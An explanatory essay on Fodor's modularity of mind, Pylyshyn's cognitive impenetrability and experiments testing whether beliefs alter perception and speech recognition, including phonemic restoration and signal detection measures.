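# Domain-specific and domain-general learning, and whether language is cognitively impenetrable

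## What do "module", "domain-specific" and "domain-general" mean?

Native English speakers who overhear a remark in English hear words, even if they would rather ignore it. They can't choose to hear the stream of noise that someone who doesn't know the language would hear. Cognitive scientists agree that this happens but have argued for more than forty years about why. They disagree about whether children learn to understand speech with a mental mechanism made for language or with the same abilities they use to learn everything else. They also disagree about whether, once a person has learned a language, the part of the mind that turns sounds into sentences has access to what the listener believes and wants.

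### Fodor's proposal

Much of the vocabulary of the dispute comes from *The Modularity of Mind*, a short book by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983). Fodor divided the mind into sense organs, input systems and central systems. Suppose the remark on the bus was "It's raining". The ear converts vibrations in the air into signals that the brain can use, and adds nothing to them. An input system works out from those signals which sentence the speaker uttered. Central systems then determine whether the passenger believes the speaker and whether to get out an umbrella.

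Fodor classed language with seeing and hearing, and apart from thought, because he held that they do similar jobs. Vision infers from a pattern of light in the eye which objects caused it, and comprehension infers from a pattern of sound which sentence the speaker intended. Both inferences go from an effect on the body to its cause in the world, both can be wrong, and both provide a description for thought to work on.

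Input systems, Fodor proposed, are modules. He listed nine features that modules tend to share, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains them in turn, often with examples from language:

1. A module is domain-specific: it handles one kind of subject matter, so a system for analysing sentences does nothing with colours or with the sound of a passing lorry.
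2. Its operation is mandatory, as the bus passenger finds. Given the right sounds it starts, and it runs to the end.
3. The rest of the mind has little access to its inner workings. Listeners are aware of what someone said, and unaware of the analyses of sounds, words and grammar that came before.
4. It is fast. People who repeat speech aloud while they listen to it can stay about a quarter of a second behind the speaker, which is roughly one syllable.
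5. It is informationally encapsulated, meaning that while it works it cannot use information stored outside it. An encapsulated sentence analyser has the sound and a grammar of the language to go on, and nothing else.
6. Its outputs are shallow, that is, cheap to compute and fairly general in content. It might deliver the words of a sentence and their grammatical arrangement, and leave to thought the matter of what the speaker was hinting at.
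7. It has a fixed place in the brain. Researchers once believed, for example, that Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe, served the production of speech and nothing else.
8. It breaks down in characteristic ways: some people lose complex grammar after brain damage while the rest of their thinking stays normal.
9. It develops at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order. Children in all cultures produce single words at about 12 months, clipped phrases at about 18 and complex grammar at about 24.

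Fodor counts a system as modular if it has most of these features "to some interesting extent", so modularity comes in degrees. Some of the features matter more than others, and he did not mean them as a definition.

Encapsulation is the most important of these features, partly because it helps to explain several of the others. A system that uses little information can run quickly and with little computation, and one with no access to a person's wishes will run whether or not the person wants it to. Fodor also needed encapsulation to distinguish perception from thought. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) compared both with reflexes. Someone who trusts an old friend completely will still blink if the friend's finger comes at their eye fast enough. The blink is unintelligent in two respects, since it involves no inference and ignores what the person believes about the friend.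 Choosing a chess move is intelligent in both respects. On Fodor's account, perception involves inference, as thought does, but runs without access to most of what the person believes, as a reflex does.

Fodor argued that earlier psychologists had missed this possibility because they drew an invalid conclusion from a true premise. Sound alone does not settle which sentence someone uttered, so the listener's mind must supply background information. This does not imply that it can use everything the listener knows. Fodor pictured a module as a special-purpose computer with its own database, and what that database contains affects what counts as evidence against the module. Listeners may well make out real words more easily than invented ones, but this is no objection to a language module, because a grammar includes a vocabulary, and the vocabulary of English is the kind of information the module's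 database would hold.

Fodor guessed that the mind evolved such limited parts because an animal needs to perceive what is nearby at that moment, and one that sees what it expects or hopes to see will not live long. He thought slower systems with more information could correct errors in perception afterwards.

### Why belief formation is different

Whether the passenger should believe that it is raining may depend on whether the speaker likes to tease, on this morning's forecast, or on the dry coats of the people who have just got on. Nobody could list in advance all the beliefs that might matter. Fodor took science as his model. Any finding can in principle bear on any hypothesis, if someone sees the connection, so a finding in botany could bear on a hypothesis in astronomy. How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis also depends on features of the whole body of belief, such as how simple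 it would be with the hypothesis included. A system that forms beliefs therefore needs access, at least potentially, to everything the person believes. An encapsulated system lacks that access, so the systems that form beliefs are not modules.

The argument relies on an analogy between scientific and everyday reasoning, and everyday reasoning is surely less thorough. But the argument only requires that people draw on a fairly wide range of information when they form everyday beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument as hard to resist for anyone who thinks modules must be encapsulated.

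Dan Sperber, in *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, looked for a way round this problem. He suggested that a mind could consist entirely of limited devices, many of them ready to run at any moment and competing for limited processing resources. A person who sees a wet street normally infers that it has rained, but not if they remember that the street is washed on the first of every month and that today is the first. On Sperber's proposal, the usual inference does not go ahead because the fact about street-washing is prominent at the time and so attracts resources, without any central system having to survey everything the person knows. The mind as a whole would then respond to context although none of its parts did. Sperber offered this as a line of research and admitted that it was vague. It depends mostly on whatever makes the right fact prominent at the right moment, which is close to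 what Fodor thought nobody could explain.

### Mechanisms and innate knowledge

Fodor traced the idea of domain-specific mechanisms to Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), the founder of phrenology. The older and more familiar view divides the mind into powers such as memory and judgement that are domain-general, meaning that each works on any topic. On this view, the same memory holds faces, tunes and telephone numbers. Gall denied that such powers exist. He thought that a musician's memory for music is a different mechanism from a mathematician's memory for mathematics.

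Uneven ability does not prove Gall right. Strong chess players remember the positions of chess pieces much better than they remember other things, but this advantage disappears when the pieces are arranged in a way that makes no sense in the game. Fodor's explanation was that people in general remember what they understand, so the advantage need not come from a special memory for chess. Similarly, an impressive and uneven skill with language could still come from general-purpose mechanisms.

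As Fodor read Noam Chomsky, the linguist who did most to revive talk of mental faculties, the language faculty is a body of innate information, not a mechanism of the kind Fodor had in mind. On this view, children are born with information about what human languages can be like, and they combine it with the utterances they hear to work out the grammar of their own language. (Whether children have such information is much disputed.) Fodor illustrated the contrast with the well-known finding that people can hold about seven unrelated items in short-term memory and repeat them back. The natural explanation is that the memory mechanism has limited room. No one supposes that people know a rule telling them to keep seven items and drop the others.

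People could have innate knowledge of a subject without having a mechanism devoted to it. If the axioms of arithmetic were innate, people might still reason with them using the same abilities they bring to legal questions and tax returns, so there would be innate knowledge of arithmetic but no arithmetic module. Knowledge and mechanism can also go together, and to some extent they must, because a grammar in the head does nothing until some mechanism applies it. In *Modularity*, Richard Samuels (2026) describes a further reading of Chomsky, on which the language faculty is a capacity described in the abstract, rather than a mechanism or a store of information. One can describe the ability to add in this way, as a function that takes pairs of numbers to their sums, without saying how anyone adds them.

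### How "module" came to mean less

From the 1990s onwards, several authors argued that the whole mind is modular, including the systems that reason and make decisions. Sperber was defending this view, known as "massive modularity", and he accepted modules as small as a single concept. Fodor's list plainly does not fit reasoning, so these authors shortened it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers dropped most of it in 2006. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he kept a weak kind of encapsulation, in which a system may use some outside information but not all of it. In *Modularity in Cognition*, published the same year, Barrett and Kurzban went further and made functional specialisation the defining feature of a module. On their view, a module is a system that natural selection shaped to do a particular job, and researchers have to find out case by case whether it is fast, automatic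 or encapsulated.

The change had some justification. Sperber complained that encapsulation is too easy a criterion to meet, because it is hard to think of any mental device with access to all the information in the mind. Barrett and Kurzban reasonably concluded that a system is encapsulated only with respect to some kinds of information, and that researchers should say which.

It also made disagreement harder to follow. Suppose an experiment showed that what listeners know about a speaker changes how they analyse the grammar of the speaker's sentence. Fodor would count this against a language module, provided that the effect occurred during the analysis and not afterwards. Barrett and Kurzban would treat it as a discovery about which inputs a specialised system accepts, and the system could still be a module. They protested that critics kept using evidence against Fodor's features to refute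 them. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, concluded that the two sides had been "talking past one another" for decades. They argue that Fodor described the mind from the standpoint of a person with beliefs and aims, so that modules are whatever lies beyond that person's reach. On their account, evolutionary psychologists instead describe the mind as a collection of mechanisms with functions and no person at the centre. Both descriptions can be accurate. Pietraszewski and Wertz would rather drop the unqualified word.

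Theorists outside evolutionary psychology also disagree about what a module is. Butterfill (2007), in *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, found one theorist who treats domain specificity as the key to modularity, others who think everything follows from encapsulation, and others who deny that modules must have one property or the other. Butterfill also objects that a list of features, even an agreed one, doesn't explain why the features should occur together, and that without an explanation the word "module" only labels a finding. This criticism of the lists seems fair. Fodor did try to explain part of his list by arguing that encapsulation makes a system fast and automatic, but that doesn't explain why an encapsulated system should be innate.

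Apart from dropping the word "module", the safest option is to use it only in Fodor's sense and to use plainer terms for the separate properties.

### Three separate questions

Fodor's concept of a module combines answers to three separate questions about language: whether the learning mechanism is specific to language, whether the resulting system is specific to language, and whether the person's beliefs can affect processing in that system.

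The first question is how the ability arises. A domain-specific learner acquires one kind of subject matter by means it does not use for others, while a domain-general learner uses the same means for many kinds. The second question is what the ability covers once a person has it. A domain-specific system handles only one kind of subject matter, however it arose. The third question is how information flows while the system is working.

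Reading shows that people can develop what looks like a specialised system without a learning mechanism made for it. Writing is a recent invention, and no one supposes that evolution equipped people with a mechanism for learning to read. Yet practised readers have something that behaves like a specialised system. Literate adults can hardly look at a printed word in a familiar script without reading it, and reading can be impaired in people whose thinking is otherwise normal. Barrett and Kurzban suggest that reading may recruit older systems for identifying objects such as tools and animals. If so, learning to read builds on existing systems, but those systems are not specific to reading. Fodor himself allowed that learning could in principle produce elaborate and specialised structure in the brain, though he thought it unlikely. So finding a patch of brain tissue that responds only to language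 would not by itself show that children learn language with a mechanism made for that purpose.

The inference also fails in the other direction. As in the imaginary case of innate arithmetic, children might be born with information about possible languages and use general powers of reasoning to apply it. Some of the information guiding their learning would then be specific to language, even though the system that processed it would not be.

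A domain-specific system is not necessarily closed to belief. Domain specificity limits what a system takes as input, whereas encapsulation limits what information it can consult when processing that input. Barrett and Kurzban compare such a system to a pipe, where domain specificity concerns what can enter and encapsulation concerns whether anything can interfere along the way. Sperber's example is a device that recognises words by looking up speech sounds in a mental dictionary. If the device also had access to everything the person knows, talk of fishing would make it readier to hear "eel" than "wheel". It would still accept only speech, so it would be as domain-specific as before, but it would no longer be encapsulated. Conversely, a system that sorted sounds of every kind by the direction they came from, whatever the listener believed about their source, would be closed to belief without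 being specific to language.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a psychologist and computer scientist, asked the third question under the name of cognitive impenetrability. A system is cognitively impenetrable if the person's beliefs and goals do not directly alter its operation in a way that makes sense given their content. This is a narrower property than encapsulation. For example, a speech system that used the sight of the speaker's lips, but none of the listener's beliefs, could be impenetrable while still drawing on information from another sense.

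### What Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed together

Fodor introduced the idea of modules, and Pylyshyn that of impenetrability. Their joint 1988 paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, is famous in discussions of artificial intelligence, but it is about neither idea. It starts from the observation that abilities in language come in related groups. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A traveller who had memorised a phrase book, by contrast, could know one phrase without knowing similar ones. If the mind builds its representation of a sentence out of parts, such as a verb and two names, we would expect the two abilities to go together, because the same parts in another order make the other sentence. Artificial neural networks do not have to represent sentences in parts. A network might therefore handle both sentences, but the fact that it is a network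 does not explain why the two abilities always go together.

The challenge is to explain systematicity, so a network that behaves well does not automatically meet it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) judge in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that the challenge "remains unmet", because they found that one network proposed as an answer had difficulty with rules slightly different from those in its training. The network was also unsystematic on many problems of the kind it had trained on.

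### Learners in general

An artificial neural network is a learner with a very simple design. It consists of many small computing elements, called units, with connections between them. Each unit adds up the activity that reaches it and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In most networks the units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, and each later layer works on the results of the one before. Training consists of repeatedly giving the network examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it.

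Any set of examples fits more than one conclusion, whether the learner is a network or a child. Suppose a learner has met "walk" and "walked", and "talk" and "talked". One rule that fits is that English verbs add "-ed" to refer to the past. Another is that only verbs ending in "-alk" do so. Only the first rule produces "jumped" from "jump". A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one such rule over another. The bias may come from the learner's design, the way it trains or what it has learned before, and it need not be specific to language. For example, a preference for short rules would favor the first rule here and would apply just as well to music or arithmetic. A domain-general learner has such preferences too, since without any it would have no grounds for choosing "jumped".

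## What is cognitive impenetrability, and how can it be tested?

Pylyshyn (1980) introduced cognitive impenetrability in *Computation and Cognition* to settle what a theory of the mind may take for granted. He treated thinking as a kind of computation, and explaining what a computer does requires separating the machine from the program it is running. The machine's basic operations, such as fetching a stored number, stay the same from one program to the next. Pylyshyn called the mind's equivalent its functional architecture. He attributed the rest of cognition to what the person represents, including beliefs and goals, and to the procedures that work on those representations.

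Theorists who cannot tell the mind's architecture, its set of basic operations, from the processes built out of those operations can explain anything too easily. They could account for skill at chess by supposing that the mind has a basic operation called "find the winning move". Pylyshyn guarded against this by ruling that nothing counts as a basic operation if the person's beliefs and goals can influence it. Theorists describe the architecture to explain how a new belief leads to new behaviour. If the architecture changed along with the belief, it would itself need explaining.

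Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental Imagery*, illustrated the difference with a box of unknown construction that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, unless the sequence long-short-long-short has just occurred. The pulses spell English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", so an engineer who opened the box to find a circuit behind the pattern would be wasting their time. If the box transmitted a text in another language, the pattern could disappear even though the wiring stayed the same.

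Psychologists can make the engineer's mistake when they study people. In 1978, Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues asked participants to memorise a map, imagine it, and concentrate on one place. The experimenter then named a second place, and participants pressed a button when they could "see" it in their image. They took longer when the second place was further away, and many researchers concluded that mental images have spatial dimensions, as pictures do. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon instead showed participants a map with a light at each place, switched one light off as the next came on, and asked them to imagine the lights switching. Distance no longer affected how long they took. Participants in the original experiment probably took longer because they knew that scanning a real map takes time, and imagined scanning one. If so, we can learn little from the delay about how the mind stores images.

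### The criterion

Pylyshyn (1984), in the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture*, defined cognitive penetrability as the "rationally explicable alterability" of a component's behaviour when goals and beliefs change. Suppose people's behaviour follows one function, *f*₁, when they believe one thing, and another, *f*₂, when they believe something else. The process is penetrable if the content of the two beliefs explains the difference between the functions. In the map example, response time rises with distance under *f*₁ and stays flat under *f*₂, and what participants thought they were imagining explains the difference.

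To count as penetration, a belief's influence has to make sense given what the belief is about. Someone who believes that a fierce dog is loose in the yard may have wider pupils, and so take in more light, but the belief gives them no reason to think the yard is brighter. Pylyshyn did not count changes in the pupil, or in the direction of gaze, as penetration. An influence can still count if it relies on a rough rule of thumb or even a guess, as long as it depends on what the belief means.

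The influence must also be direct. A person's beliefs may give them good reason to take a drug or repeat an exercise a thousand times, and doing so may change their functional architecture. But the drug or the exercise causes that change, and the beliefs only lead the person to it.

The criterion is hard to apply because experimenters never observe a component by itself. They observe the behaviour of whole people, which is affected by their beliefs. When an instruction changes someone's answers, the belief it created may have altered the component under study or some other process involved in producing the answer.

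### An illusion that survives the ruler

The Müller-Lyer illusion is the standard example of a process that beliefs don't affect. It consists of two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads at its ends pointing outwards and the other with arrowheads pointing inwards. The line with the inward-pointing arrowheads looks longer.

Suppose a viewer who believed that the two lines differed in length measures them and finds that they are equal. If this new belief directly altered the process that determines how long the lines look, and did so in a way that made sense, the lines would now look equal, or at least more alike. They still look as different in length as they did before, although the viewer now answers yes instead of no when asked whether they are the same length. The belief therefore affects the process that produces the answer but, in this case, not the process that produces the appearance.

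Showing that one belief does not affect a process does not prove that no belief can. Pylyshyn accepted that a process must resist the influence of beliefs to be part of the cognitive architecture, but that this resistance is not sufficient. People also keep many opinions after hearing that they are false, and nobody considers those opinions basic operations of the mind.

A drawing by the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa suggests more strongly that vision follows rules of its own. When one shape partly covers another, people see the covered one as a whole shape that continues behind the first. Kanizsa drew a partly covered figure with octagons beside it. Anyone reasoning about the figure would guess that it was an octagon too, but people see a complicated, lopsided shape.

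### What Pylyshyn claimed about vision

Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?*, limited the claim to the part of seeing he called early vision. This system uses the light that reaches the eyes to work out the shapes of surfaces and their arrangement in depth. Seeing as a whole is penetrable on his account, but knowledge can affect it only before early vision, by directing attention to certain locations or properties, or after it, by influencing the judgement of what the thing is. For example, a viewer who recognises a woman across the street as Ms Jones needs a visual description of her, but may also use the knowledge that Ms Jones usually walks home at this hour.

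Pylyshyn also allowed for top-down effects within early vision, in which a more abstract stage of processing influences an earlier one. When an ambiguous line drawing of a solid object seems to flip in depth, the apparent size and brightness of its faces change too. One visual interpretation has altered others without any influence from the viewer's beliefs. So nerve fibres that run from higher areas of the brain back to visual areas do not prove that cognition penetrates early vision, because they may carry signals about attention or signals from elsewhere in vision.

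Pylyshyn's view of attention puts some limit on how freely a defender of impenetrability can use these allowances to blame attention or judgement for contrary results. He held that people can attend only to what a detectable physical property picks out. A guest at a noisy party can attend to the voice on the left or to the highest voice, but not to only those sounds that will turn out to make sense, because that would require understanding them first.

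Some indirect support comes from a patient whom Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch described in 1987. After a stroke he could no longer recognise familiar objects by sight, or even his wife's face. He could still make out the parts of an object, draw objects from memory and recognise them by touch, and his reasoning was intact. He could use general knowledge to work out what an object was from its parts, but only slowly and with effort, as one solves a puzzle. This suggests that people do not normally recognise objects by such inference. Pylyshyn concluded that the patient lacked a purely visual stage, but conceded that the case could not show whether belief influences that stage in other people.

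### Momentary and slow penetration

The Müller-Lyer illusion is stronger for some people than for others. Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits reported in 1966 that adults in Western societies were more susceptible than adults elsewhere, and that hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari were almost immune. Within societies, children were generally more susceptible than adults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich took these data to show that vision is penetrable over time, meaning that years of experience change how the lines look, although no belief changes it immediately.

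McCauley and Henrich cautioned that the data suggest surroundings matter during a period of childhood, but do not show that adults' vision remains open to change. An effect of experience on perception also need not be an effect of belief. In *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception*, Firestone and Scholl (2016) discuss an experiment in which people tended to see a familiar outline, such as a woman's profile, as an object and the area beside it as background. Turning the picture upside down removed the effect, even for participants who knew what the upside-down shape was. Repeated exposure had made participants more sensitive to certain contours, and knowing what the shape depicted had no further effect.

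Language processing changes slowly in this way, since children come to hear the words of the language they grow up with, such as Polish in Warsaw or Spanish in Lima. The dispute about impenetrability concerns momentary penetration, where a person learns a fact and processes the next sentence differently because of it.

### Seen lips and heard syllables

The McGurk effect, which Harry McGurk and John MacDonald reported in 1976, shows how a system could be impenetrable without being encapsulated. People who watch a film of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba" hear "da", even when they know about the dubbing.

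The system that identifies syllables is not encapsulated if it is a system for sound, because it uses visual information from outside. But if it is a system for speech, whether heard or seen, lip movements are part of its normal input and it may be encapsulated. Either way, the effect gives no reason to think that the viewer's beliefs influence the system.

Other combinations of the senses are harder to reconcile with encapsulation, but no harder to reconcile with impenetrability. For example, a single flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no plausible specialised system that would take in both the flash and the beeps. But Firestone and Scholl point out that the beeps have their effect within a tenth of a second, whether or not the viewer wants them to.

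Since impenetrability is also independent of domain specificity, there are four possible combinations:

| | Closed to belief | Open to belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Domain-specific** | Working out the shapes of surfaces from light, on Pylyshyn's account | Deciding whom a pronoun refers to |
| **Domain-general** | The amount of room in short-term memory | Working out what caused a noise outside the window |

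Pronouns are specific to language, but almost any fact can affect how people interpret them. In "Anna phoned Maria because she had missed the meeting", a listener who knows that Anna chaired the meeting will take "she" to be Maria. Short-term memory, by contrast, holds digits, names and tunes, but offering people a prize for remembering more does not increase its capacity. Grouping digits into familiar dates changes what people store without increasing that capacity.

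### Thrown balls and judged distances

Since the 1940s, experiments have seemed to show that beliefs and wishes alter what people see. Jerome Bruner's early work, which included a report that poor children overestimate the size of coins, inspired about 300 experiments within a decade. A second wave began in the 1990s. Firestone (2019), in *Précis of "Cognition Does Not Affect Perception"*, counted more than 175 papers since 1995, including reports that desirable objects look closer and that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks.

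*Perceiving Distance* (Witt, Proffitt and Epstein, 2004) is one such report. Participants who threw a heavy ball at a target estimated that it was farther away than those who threw a light ball did. Greater throwing effort increased the estimates only of people who intended to throw to the target next, and greater walking effort increased the estimates only of people who intended to walk to it. This looks very much like cognitive penetration, because a person's goal changes apparent distance in a way that fits the goal.

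But participants who found the target hard to reach might have concluded that it was further away than it looked. Adam Woods, John Philbeck and Jerome Danoff tested this in 2009 by varying the instructions. They asked some participants how far away the target "visually appears", and others how far away they felt it to be, "taking all nonvisual factors into account". The weight of the ball affected the estimates only in the second group.

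As Firestone and Scholl argue, this result favours an effect on judgement. It is not conclusive on its own, since a small effect in the first group could have gone undetected, and the second group's instructions strongly encouraged participants to consider the throwing. But it does show that the original experiment, whose instructions did not specify what kind of distance to estimate, could not distinguish between the distance looking longer and participants judging it to be longer.

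### Six ways to be misled

Firestone and Scholl argued that none of the reported effects convincingly shows that belief or desire changes what people see. They traced the reports to six mistakes and offered these as a checklist for later experiments.

1. *Looking only for confirmation.* Art historians once supposed that El Greco painted elongated figures because a defect of his eyes stretched everything he saw. It would have stretched his canvas as well, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. The same reasoning applies to a report that people rate a room as darker after thinking about their unethical acts. Firestone and Scholl had participants choose a grey patch to match the room. If everything looked darker the patches would too, and the effect should have vanished. It persisted, so it could not have been an effect on how things looked.
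2. *Confusing perception with judgement*, as in the estimates of distance.
3. *Letting participants guess the purpose.* People who held a wide rod across their bodies judged a gap to be narrower. When the experimenters said that the rod was for keeping balance, the effect disappeared.
4. *Overlooking differences in the stimuli.* Participants judged a Black face to be darker than a White face of the same average brightness. Firestone blurred the pictures until most people thought both faces were of the same race, and those people still judged the first picture to be darker.
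5. *Overlooking attention.* Things that people attend to can look larger and closer, which may explain why golfers' performance affects their estimates of the size of the hole.
6. *Confusing perception with memory.* People identify briefly shown words about morality more accurately than other words. But "law", "crime" and "guilty" are related to one another, so each may simply bring the next to mind.

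These cases vary in strength. The grey patches rule out the original explanation if the supposed darkening would affect the room and the patches equally. The blurred faces show that race is not needed to produce a difference in apparent brightness, but it may still add to the difference in the unblurred pictures.

### Replies to the sceptics

One reply draws on predictive processing, a general theory according to which the brain is a hierarchy where each level predicts the activity of the level below, and only prediction errors travel upwards. Andy Clark concluded that this blurs the boundary between perception and thought and might abolish it, because perceiving would mean using what one knows to explain sensory input.

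The Müller-Lyer illusion is a problem for the simplest version of this view, because a viewer who has measured the lines should predict that they are equal but still sees one as longer. Others who accept the theory draw weaker conclusions from it, several of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Jakob Hohwy expects beliefs to penetrate perception only when the input is noisy or uncertain, which would explain why the illusion persists when the lines are clearly drawn. Fiona Macpherson argues that predictive processing allows penetration without requiring it. Zoe Drayson points out that each level of processing may depend on the one directly above it without depending on every level above that. The theory therefore does not settle whether beliefs penetrate perception, and experimenters still have to find out how far down a given belief's influence reaches.

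Another reply is that a system can be partly penetrable and still be a module. E. J. Green (2020) proposes that thought can alter perception, but only within strict limits that do not apply to thought itself. Sam Clarke (2021) suggests that thought acts where perceptual modules connect. Forming a mental image, for example, might change what a module receives without changing the module's own store of information.

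Theorists hold that modules are encapsulated partly because a system that had to consider everything a person knows would be hopelessly slow. Green and Clarke both think modules as they define them avoid this problem. Tyler Brooke-Wilson (2023) denies that encapsulation is either necessary or sufficient for avoiding it. A system can have access to everything a person knows without consulting all of it. If Green or Clarke is right, a single proven effect of belief on a system would refute Pylyshyn's thesis about that system but would not stop it from being a module. Researchers would then need to find out which beliefs affect the system and how strongly.

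### A test for language

Pylyshyn listed understanding a newspaper and interpreting pronouns among the plainly penetrable abilities. A test of language therefore has to target an earlier stage, either identifying speech sounds and words or working out the grammar of a sentence. *Bottoms up! How top-down pitfalls ensnare speech perception researchers too*, a commentary on Firestone and Scholl's paper, warns that research on speech is widely susceptible to the mistakes their paper identifies.

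The experimenter has to vary what listeners believe while keeping the sound the same. Suppose listeners read that Ruth runs a zoo and Clare runs a fruit shop, then hear a recording of "That's the biggest bear I've ever seen", altered so that the first sound of "bear" is close to halfway between "b" and "p". The experimenter tells half of them that the speaker is Ruth and the other half that it is Clare. If the first group hears "bear" more often, neither the text nor the recording can explain the difference, because both were the same for everyone. A cover story about the purpose of the experiment would make it harder for listeners to guess which answer the experimenter wants.

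Counting the answers is not enough, because listeners who are unsure may simply choose the likelier word. Signal detection theory provides a way to separate how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to give a particular answer. Suppose half the recordings are slightly nearer to "b" and half slightly nearer to "p". Let *H* be the proportion of the first kind that a listener calls "bear", and *F* the proportion of the second kind that the listener wrongly calls "bear". Sensitivity is then

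*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. A listener with *H* at 84 per cent and *F* at 16 per cent has a *d′* of about 1 − (−1) = 2. If the belief that Ruth is speaking raises these figures to 93 and 31 per cent, *d′* is about 1.5 − (−0.5), which is still 2. The listener says "bear" much more often and is no better or worse at telling the recordings apart.

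Pylyshyn warned against inferring that a change in *d′* must come from perception, or that a change in readiness must come from judgement. A belief could act inside the perceptual system by lowering the amount of evidence it needs for a "b", and this would appear as greater readiness. *d′* can also rise when only readiness has changed. Listeners who are readier to hear "bear" may also be readier to hear "dare", but those errors are not counted if "dare" is not a permitted answer.

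A better task is one in which cognitive penetration would make listeners less accurate. Arthur Samuel used such a task in 1981, asking listeners whether a burst of noise had covered a speech sound or replaced it. If listeners' expectations make the perceptual system supply the missing sound, the two cases should become harder to tell apart. Merely preferring the more likely word would not have that effect. The task can also help test Hohwy's prediction that belief has more influence when the input is noisy. Pylyshyn would expect more guessing in noise too, so both views would fit a result in which listeners gave the likely answer more often.

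To be convincing, the measurement must also be made while the listener is still analysing the sound. Researchers have used the P300, a change in electrical activity at the scalp about 300 to 600 milliseconds after certain stimuli, to exclude effects on the choice of response, because it is delayed when a stimulus is harder to pick out but not when the response is more awkward to make. But it does not exclude effects of memory or inference, and by the time it occurs a speaker has usually gone on to another syllable. Even an early effect might come from attention that the listener had directed in advance, for instance to a particular voice or pitch, which is another reason to use the same recording for both groups.

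Associations between words are the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. Fodor's language module contains a vocabulary, and Pylyshyn allowed that it might also contain links between words that often occur together. After listeners read about Ruth and her zoo, her name alone might bring "bear" to mind. To test this, the experimenter could add that Ruth and Clare have swapped jobs for the day. If listeners who think they are hearing Ruth still lean towards "bear", an association is enough to explain the effect. If they switch to "pear", they have drawn an inference from what they were told. The experimenter would still need to determine whether that inference affected their analysis of the sound or only their choice of answer.

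## Can knowledge change which speech sounds and words a listener hears?

Few speech experiments have varied listeners' beliefs as directly as the imagined one about Ruth and Clare. Most have varied the word or sentence around an unclear sound, and researchers disagree about whether such results count against a language module. Fodor set three conditions for counting a result against the module. The information that influences the listener must come from outside the module. It must change what listeners perceive, not just what they conclude afterwards. And it must affect the system that handles ordinary speech, not a backup that people rely on when a recording is too poor for the module to process.

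### Filling in a missing sound

In *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* (1970), Richard Warren played 20 students a recorded sentence about state governors meeting with their legislatures. He had replaced the first "s" of "legislatures" and the edges of the neighboring sounds with a 120-millisecond cough. Nineteen students reported that no speech sound was missing, and the other named the wrong one. None could say exactly where the cough came, and half placed it outside the word. Results were similar when another 20 students heard a tone instead of the cough.

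Graduate students and staff who knew the "s" had been cut from the recording still heard it as distinctly as the sounds that were there. Like the Müller-Lyer illusion, this one persists even when people know the truth. The listener's mind must supply the missing information, but the vocabulary of English is enough, since no other sound would complete a word. The result therefore fits Fodor's account, in which the language module has its own vocabulary.

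What reaches the ear limits how much knowledge can add to what listeners hear. When Warren replaced the "s" with silence, people noticed the gap and knew where it was. Warren and Obusek, in *Speech perception and phonemic restorations*, also found that listeners restored sounds less often when the gap was silent. A cough could have drowned out an "s", but silence shows that the speaker did not produce one.

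A listener's vocabulary cannot explain every case, however. Warren and Roslyn Warren, also in 1970, described sentences in which several words would fit the gap. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, listeners who hear "The *eel is on the axle", where the asterisk marks the missing sound, report "wheel", but they report "peel" if the last word is "orange". Both are English words, so something about the rest of the sentence must determine which one listeners report.

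But "axle" comes after the gap. Listeners cannot have used it to predict the missing sound, so they must have either briefly delayed identifying the sound or revised their first impression. Fodor thought the dispute was usually about whether perception uses background information predictively, and a word that comes too late for that is weak evidence against him. "Axle" may also favour "wheel" simply because the two words often occur together.

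### Hearing or guessing?

A listener who reports "wheel" may have heard the "wh" or may have inferred it. Samuel's 1981 task separates these possibilities better than Warren's. Listeners judged whether noise covered a speech sound in a recording or replaced it.

Let *H* be the proportion of covered sounds that listeners correctly call covered, and *F* the proportion of replaced sounds that they wrongly call covered. The formula for sensitivity, *d′*, is the same as before. A common measure of bias is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which is negative when listeners lean towards answering "covered". These figures are invented:

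| | *H* | *F* | Sensitivity, *d′* | Bias, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No helpful context | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Context that restores the sound | 69% | 50% | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Context that only encourages the answer "covered" | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Both kinds of context lead listeners to report half of the missing sounds as present, but only the kind that restores the sound makes the two versions harder to tell apart.

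Samuel found that listeners were worse at telling the versions apart in real words than in invented ones, so knowing a word lowered sensitivity. Making the word predictable from the rest of the sentence made listeners more inclined to call it intact, but did not lower their sensitivity. This is roughly what we would expect from Fodor's account, which places vocabulary inside the module and the meaning of the sentence outside it.

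Fodor dismissed the effect of sentence context as a bias in responding. David Caplan, commenting on Fodor, asked where else context could act. The meaning of a sentence carries no direct information about speech sounds and can only make a certain word more likely, so its influence would look like a bias wherever in the mind it occurred.

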